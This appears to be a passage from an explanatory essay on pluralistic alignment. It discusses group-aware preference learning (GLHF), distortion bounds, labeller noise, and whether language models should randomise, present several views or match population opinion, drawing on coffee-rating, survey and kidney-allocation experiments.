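Suppose half of users value the first of two responses at 1 and the second at 0, and the other half value them the other way round. Any fixed distribution gives an average of 0.5. A policy that receives each user's type as input can always give the response that user prefers, which raises the average to 1. Its distortion is one half, because distortion still compares it with the best fixed distribution.

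If the groups don't overlap, a developer can simply run NLHF for each one. But a user might be over 45, a woman and a parent, and can receive only one policy. Treating every combination separately would split the data among as many as 2^K combinations for K groups. Brodkey and colleagues' method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), avoids this by keeping one distribution and one weight for each group:

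1. A new labeller arrives, and the method averages the distributions of all the groups the labeller belongs to, using their weights. This average is the current policy for that labeller.
2. The labeller compares two responses. In the active version, the method draws one response from the current policy and picks the other at random.
3. Each of the labeller's groups raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. A group's weight also rises if its own distribution did better than the current policy.
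4. After the last comparison, the final policy averages the policies from all the rounds.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no fixed distribution beats the final policy by more than a small margin on average within any group. The linear inequality then gives every group the same distortion limit that NLHF gives the whole population.

The limit on distortion is tighter for groups whose members agree. If members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the model to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. Partial agreement also helps. Suppose η is 5, and a group's average satisfaction would be 0.80 if each member got their own favourite and 0.78 under the best single distribution. With enough data, GLHF gives the group an average of at least about 0.75.

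The formula requires far more data than the experiments used, although the amount grows slowly with the number of groups. With four responses and six groups, one of which makes up 14% of the population, it requires roughly 190,000 comparisons from that group's members to bring the margin below 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which people tasted four coffees and rated each from 1 to 5. They used ratings from 3,369 people in six overlapping groups: everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people who rated their own coffee expertise low, parents, and people who work from home. They simulated one comparison per person in the training set and measured satisfaction using the ratings of people left out of training. In the main test, the simulated choice was always the coffee the person had rated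 higher, with ties broken at random.

| Method | Distortion in the worst-served group | Distortion for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with six groups | 1.08 | 0.992 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.005 |
| GLHF with everyone as the only group | 1.25 | 1.012 |
| Each coffee equally often, no training | 1.12 | above 1.012 |

These ratios were measured in one population and are not worst cases. NLHF's average satisfaction across the whole population was within 1% of that of the best fixed distribution, but the worst-off group was less satisfied than it would have been with a coffee picked at random. Allowing NLHF to move further from equal probabilities raised the overall average but lowered satisfaction among older people, women and people with less expertise.

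GLHF kept most of its lead when Brodkey and colleagues added noise. With η at 4, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.09 under GLHF and 1.27 under NLHF. With η at 1 or below, a version that compared random pairs did slightly worse than no training.

In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rated six explanations of why the sky is blue while playing 16 different personas. In the worst-served group, distortion was 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for NLHF. Those ratings came from one model, so they don't measure human disagreement.

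The coffee results are good evidence that knowing about users can matter more than the choice of a single policy. They are weaker evidence about GLHF itself. The researchers explored the data before choosing the groups, and they deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average. NLHF received no information about groups, and the tests didn't include other methods that use group information. The tests also left out RLHF, so they can't show whether RLHF or NLHF leaves people more satisfied.

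The theory doesn't explain the results either. The distortion limit is infinite when choices contain no noise. The formula also allows a margin of about 2.5 for the group aged 45 and over, although no margin can be larger than 1.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Distortion measures the worst case, so a method with lower distortion can still give some populations a lower average. Suppose each of the five people choosing colours values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0. Red then has an average utility of 0.7 and blue 0.6. With η at 5, labellers choose blue over red 56% of the time, so NLHF without a penalty always answers blue, while RLHF answers red, which has the higher average. With η at 1, both methods answer red.

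RLHF gives higher average satisfaction when users' utilities are evenly spaced, because Borda scores measure exactly that kind of utility. NLHF does better in populations where a few people care intensely and the data contain misleading comparisons. Nobody has measured which kind of population is more common among language model users.

The model assumes that all labellers have the same noise level. If some are more careful than others, we can't tell from the data whether consistent choices reflect care or strong preferences. Suppose 40% of people prefer a to b by 0.1 and have an η of 20, while the other 60% prefer b to a by 0.1 and have an η of 5. Labellers then choose a 58% of the time, although b has the higher average utility.

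The NLHF proof can be adapted to labellers who differ in reliability by using the most reliable labeller's η in the slope η/4 and the least reliable labeller's η in k. If η ranges from 1 to 5, the limit rises from 2.53 to 5.4. Labellers may also make mistakes unrelated to how much they care, such as picking the longer answer out of habit, and no value of η describes those.

Averaging utilities requires a common scale. In the coffee test, moving from 1 to 2 counts as much as moving from 4 to 5, and one person's 4 counts as much as another's. Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on what counts as zero. If the best policy averages 0.64 and another averages 0.50, the ratio is 1.28. Adding 0.5 to every utility would reduce it to 1.14, although nobody's preferences would have changed. Capping every utility at 1 also limits how much a desperate need can outweigh a mild preference.

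Ten apples are a reasonable gamble for Ann alone, because her expected number of good fruits is more than three times as high as with the basket. If three people with different tastes each get ten apples, one gets ten good fruits and the other two get none, while the basket gives each of them one. The averages are the same as in Ann's case, but many people would choose the basket for the group. Gölz and colleagues describe a high average as necessary but not sufficient for serving a varied population, and they leave measures of fairness to future work.

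## When should a model answer at random at all?

Answering at random is easiest to justify when people want different things, every candidate answer is acceptable, and the model will answer many times. If one candidate is false or dangerous, or someone will act on a single answer, random choice is hardest to justify. In cases between these, the model can often describe the disagreement to users instead of picking one answer at random.

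### The case for a random draw

Suppose half of a population prefers response A and half prefers B. A model that always answers A never gives the second half the response it prefers, while a coin toss gives both halves the same chance. This argument supports rules that set each response's probability to its share of first choices. It does not support maximal lotteries, which would always choose the majority's response if even one person changed sides.

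A lottery over responses can give everyone the same expected utility and still leave people unequal after the draw. Halpern and colleagues compare a compromise response worth 2 to everyone with a divisive one worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is 2 × 2 = 4 for the compromise and 3 × 1 = 3 for the divisive response. A third response could reverse the second, giving 1 to the people who had 3 and 3 to the others. Tossing a coin between the two divisive responses gives everyone an expected utility of 2, the same as the compromise, but after the toss half of the people have only 1. The lottery is as fair as the compromise if fairness concerns people's expected utility, and less fair if it concerns what they end up with. The difference narrows for someone who uses the model every day, since they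 will win some draws and lose others, but not for someone who asks a single important question.

Sampling answers in proportion to labellers' preferences also exposes a population of users to more views. If 60% of labellers favour one answer and 40% another, about 400,000 of a million users will see the second. Halpern and colleagues note that such sampling counters the tendency of trained models to repeat a few high-scoring outputs, and is particularly useful for creative work. But the variety is across users, so someone who asks once sees one view and may never learn that there were others.

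The proportions also come from the labellers, who may not resemble the users. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) chose raters by lot, using a method from citizens' assemblies. They started with PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each judgement, and drew a panel of 145 raters who roughly matched US adults on seven attributes, including age, religion and education. They then trained Llama models on the panel's preferences alone. These models were better at following 75 principles, written by a separate representative panel, than models trained on all the raters' preferences. The ranking was the same under six ways of combining the results. A developer could choose labellers by lot in this way and still train a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt.

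The remaining argument for a lottery is that a fixed answer can hide an arbitrary choice. When majorities form a cycle, a model with one fixed answer has to ignore some majority. In the balanced cycle of colours, RLHF settled on green because of random variation in training, and nobody had decided that it should. A lottery at least makes the arbitrariness visible, but a developer could also break ties by a published rule, such as preferring the more cautious response. Lotteries contain hidden choices too, including the candidate responses, the labellers and the strength of the KL penalty.

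### The case against

The simplest objection is that a user sees only one answer and can't tell that it was picked at random. If someone asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, a confident answer that 40% of labellers favoured looks the same as one that all of them favoured. The model could add that opinion is split 60 to 40, but then it is already presenting both views, and picking one at random adds little.

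Some minority answers are wrong. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) warns that a model that matches a population will repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It suggests first restricting the model to reasonable answers. If three answers have shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the third is unsafe, removing it and rescaling the other two gives 56% and 44%.

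This reply works as long as someone can tell which answers are reasonable and which are correct. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. They call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. Popularity alone can satisfy either definition, so a widespread false belief could qualify. Questions of fact and safety therefore need a check that doesn't depend on how many people agree.

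Random answers are also inconsistent. With a 60 to 40 split, a user who asks twice gets two different answers 48% of the time. A developer could sample once for each user and question and reuse the result, which would keep the proportions across the population and give each person a stable answer. Rewording the question might still change the answer, and two users with identical cases could still be treated differently. Such differences are tolerable when the model is choosing a story title, but much less so when it is deciding whose post to remove. Sorensen and colleagues make the same exception for systems whose behaviour needs tight control.

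### Disagreement or error?

A model that matches the proportions of labellers' choices also copies their mistakes. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but each labeller clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. About 90% of the recorded choices will be for A, so the model will give B to about a tenth of its users, although nobody wants it, while a model that follows the majority will always answer A.

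Repeated questions, which help to separate noise from lasting disagreement, also let a developer correct for slips. If slips are independent, a labeller who slips with probability e contradicts themselves with probability 2 × e × (1 − e), which is 18% when e is 10%. The developer can work back from the 18% to the error rate and then correct the observed share:

true share = (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e).

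For an observed share of 90%, this gives a true share of (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 100%. If the observed share were 66%, with the same rate of contradictions, the true share would be 70%, and the other 30% would be real disagreement.

People contradict themselves, though perhaps not often when the choices are clear. Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed data in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. When a question appeared more than once, people answered it differently 6.9% of the time.

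Open-ended judgements may be much less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from the wording of the question. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent labellers in tests on two preference datasets, the majority's judgement about harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This is good evidence that inconsistent labels matter, but it doesn't establish that the remaining labels are closer to the truth. They also found that the inconsistency leaned in particular directions, so removing these labellers may also remove a point of view.

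Other evidence suggests that much disagreement isn't carelessness. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that found disagreement in over 30% of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure labelling error. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some labellers called hateful and others merely offensive. The labellers had also highlighted the words that justified their choice. Most pairs who disagreed had highlighted largely the same words, and some exactly the same ones, but they drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places.

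Even so, labellers can be consistent and wrong. Someone who believes a false medical claim will favour it every time, and someone who always picks the longer response will be just as consistent. Two labellers may also understand the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and that both will pass a consistency test. In that case the remedy is clearer instructions, since neither person has rejected the other's values.

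Training can filter out some random error if the data include repeated questions, but most preference datasets don't include them. No published method separates labellers' values from their consistent mistakes using comparisons alone, so a developer needs other evidence, such as fact-checking or labellers' written reasons, before deciding which prompts should have a distribution of answers.

### What the user could receive instead

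Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to handle a range of views. It can present the range in its answer, which they call Overton pluralism. It can let a user steer it towards one perspective. Or it can match a population, giving each answer as often as that population would. Only matching requires random answers, and the uses they list for it are mainly in research, such as simulating a population or testing a survey before sending it out.

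Developers can also offer several separate responses or write a consensus statement:

| What the user receives | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One random answer | Creative variety, simulated populations | Hides the other views |
| One response presenting several views | Advice, contested questions | Can make a weak view look as strong as the others |
| Several responses to choose from | Drafts, designs, matters of taste | Takes time to read and compare |
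| A consensus statement | Groups that need one shared text | May leave out what people disagree about |
| An answer adapted to the user | Personal preferences | Needs information about the user |

For most contested questions, presenting the different views seems better than picking one at random. The user learns that people disagree, and asking again produces much the same answer. To avoid false balance, the model can state how much support or evidence each view has, although Sorensen and colleagues note that language models have struggled to express certainty accurately. This approach also requires room for several answers. An early system used one model to summarise the outputs of several others, each representing a community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to cover several perspectives.

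When one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else, a model can avoid the conflict by adapting its answer to each user. A vegetarian and a meat eater can both get recipes they like. Policies that use information about groups did well in the coffee test for the same reason. Adapting answers risks stereotyping people by a broad label and, according to Halpern and colleagues, narrowing users' information and reinforcing their existing views. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a less explored approach, presenting the range of views within a particular group, which would avoid treating everyone in the group as having the same opinion.

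### Several responses to choose from

Randomness is more useful when the user sees several draws. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study a model that produces k responses, from which the user picks a favourite. They prove that if the model draws the k responses independently from a suitable policy, then for any rival response, at least k/(k + 1) of users on average will like one of the k at least as much as the rival. That is 67% for two responses and 80% for four. No method can guarantee more in general.

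The proof uses a game with k + 1 players, each of whom submits one response and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. If everyone plays the same policy, then by symmetry each player wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1). At an equilibrium, no player can win more often by switching to another response, so any response beats k responses drawn from the policy at most 1/(k + 1) of the time.

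A policy that always gives the majority's favourite gains nothing from extra draws. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B. NLHF without a penalty returns A on both of two draws, so 40% of users never see their favourite. The equilibrium for two draws gives A a probability of about 55%. Two draws then include A 80% of the time and B 70% of the time, so about 76% of users see their favourite.

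Deliberately showing one A and one B would satisfy everyone. Cai and Zheng prefer independent draws because developers can train an ordinary model to make them and run the draws in parallel, whereas a model that plans a whole set has to learn over a far larger space of combinations. Both approaches have the same worst-case guarantee.

This variety is a disadvantage if the user sees only one response. A policy designed for four draws guarantees only 20% when the model draws just once, compared with 50% for NLHF. Training may also be difficult, because there is no general proof that self-play with more than two players converges to an equilibrium.

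### Matching measured human answers

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, to reproduce the proportions of people who gave each answer to a question. One dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For example, 53.8% of people said more spending on education should be a top priority for the federal government, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, and the rest chose one of two lower options.

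Training minimised the cross-entropy loss,

loss = −sum over answers of (share of people) × log(model's probability),

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Jo measured the result by Wasserstein distance, the amount of probability that has to move multiplied by how far it moves along the scale of answers. Zero is a perfect match.

| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 |
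| Same adjustment to randomness for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best adjustment for each question, using the true answers | 0.11 |
| Trained model, questions seen in training | 0.12 |
| Trained model, new questions | 0.13 |

The small gap between the last two rows is the most encouraging result. The model had learned something about how American opinion divides that applies beyond the questions in its training data. Adjusting randomness alone can't change which answer is most likely, so it can't correct a model that ranks the answers in the wrong order.

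Jo also trained on one topic at a time and tested on others, using additional Pew surveys on eight topics. Training improved the match for nearly every pair of topics. Training on politics or COVID-19 helped most with questions about trust in institutions, which suggests that the benefit depends on how closely people's views on the two topics are related.

Short open-ended answers were much harder. The second dataset came from *Family Feud*, a game show that surveys 100 people on questions such as what people read besides books. Training reduced the average total variation distance on new questions from about 0.74 to 0.67. At a distance of 0.67, two thirds of the model's probability would have to move to other answers to match the human distribution. For about a fifth of new questions, none of the trained model's answers matched any human answer.

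The training had side effects. After training on OpinionQA, the model did worse on most of the subjects shown from the general-knowledge test MMLU. After training on *Family Feud*, it did better on MMLU but cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines. All these results come from one model with a billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently.

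Survey respondents also answer a different question from labellers. Pew asked people what they thought about education spending, not whether a chatbot should tell 54% of its users to make it a top priority. Many respondents, including those with firm opinions, might prefer a chatbot to give a balanced explanation. Matching survey answers is therefore well suited to predicting what a population thinks, but it gives little guidance on how a model should advise people in that population.

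### A lottery's average effect in one model

Some systems can't present several views, because they have to act. A kidney goes to one patient. Wojtowicz and colleagues study this kind of choice by summarising everything a system does in one list of numbers, its impact:

impact = average over choices of (probability of first option − ½) × (features of first − features of second).

If each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, their average welfare is the same weighted sum applied to the system's impact. An average welfare of zero means the system does no better for that person than a coin toss. Two systems with the same impact are therefore equally good for every person on average, even if they make different individual choices.

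A single Bradley–Terry model can match the average effect of a random dictatorship by answering at random. Suppose 60% of people want formal text and 40% want informal text, with equal strength. In half of the choices, the two texts differ in formality by 1, and in the other half by 2. Random dictatorship picks the more formal text 60% of the time in both cases. The model can't do that, because it has to respond more strongly to larger differences. But if it picks the more formal text 56% of the time for small differences and 62% for large ones, the average formality of the chosen text is the same. If everyone wanted formal text, random dictatorship would choose it every time, which a single model can approach but never reach.

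Random dictatorship is strategyproof in this setting, as is a separate majority vote on each choice. RLHF is closely related to random dictatorship. If the training questions match those in use, and the model chooses with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities, the model's impact equals that of copying a randomly chosen labeller on each question. This is a random dictatorship when labellers choose without noise and all have the same influence on every question. When choices are noisy, a labeller can gain influence by always choosing options they only slightly prefer. A small τ would also remove the equivalence, because it exaggerates majorities.

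Wojtowicz and colleagues used four sets of human choices to estimate the average welfare lost under an equal-chance random dictatorship. The loss below is expressed as a share of the highest possible average welfare.

| Choices | Average margin | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 66 points | 15.7% |
| Responses from language models | 60 points | 26.0% |
| Which charity gets donated food | 52 points | 31.0% |
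| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41 points | 41.8% |

If every choice had the same margin and everyone cared equally, the loss would be 100% minus the margin, or 59% in the last row. The measured losses are lower because the average difference in utility tends to be largest where people agree most. But in the worst case, where a few people care intensely about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite, random dictatorship can lose nearly all of the possible welfare.

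In return, welfare varied less from person to person under random dictatorship than under RLHF or the policy with the highest average welfare, at least when choices contained little noise. For the language model responses, all three policies still left some people worse off than a coin toss would. The same framework lets a developer set a minimum welfare for everyone and maximise the average subject to that. In the tests, this minimum removed the worst outcomes but lowered average welfare, and a small number of people accounted for most of that loss.

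For the language model responses, only 15 features represented the preferences of 2,387 people, and Wojtowicz and colleagues don't claim that 15 are enough in practice. More flexible utilities clearly predicted choices better only for the kidney data, where ignoring them would have reduced welfare by about 1%. The welfare figures also come from utilities fitted to choices, so a careful labeller can be mistaken for someone with strong preferences.
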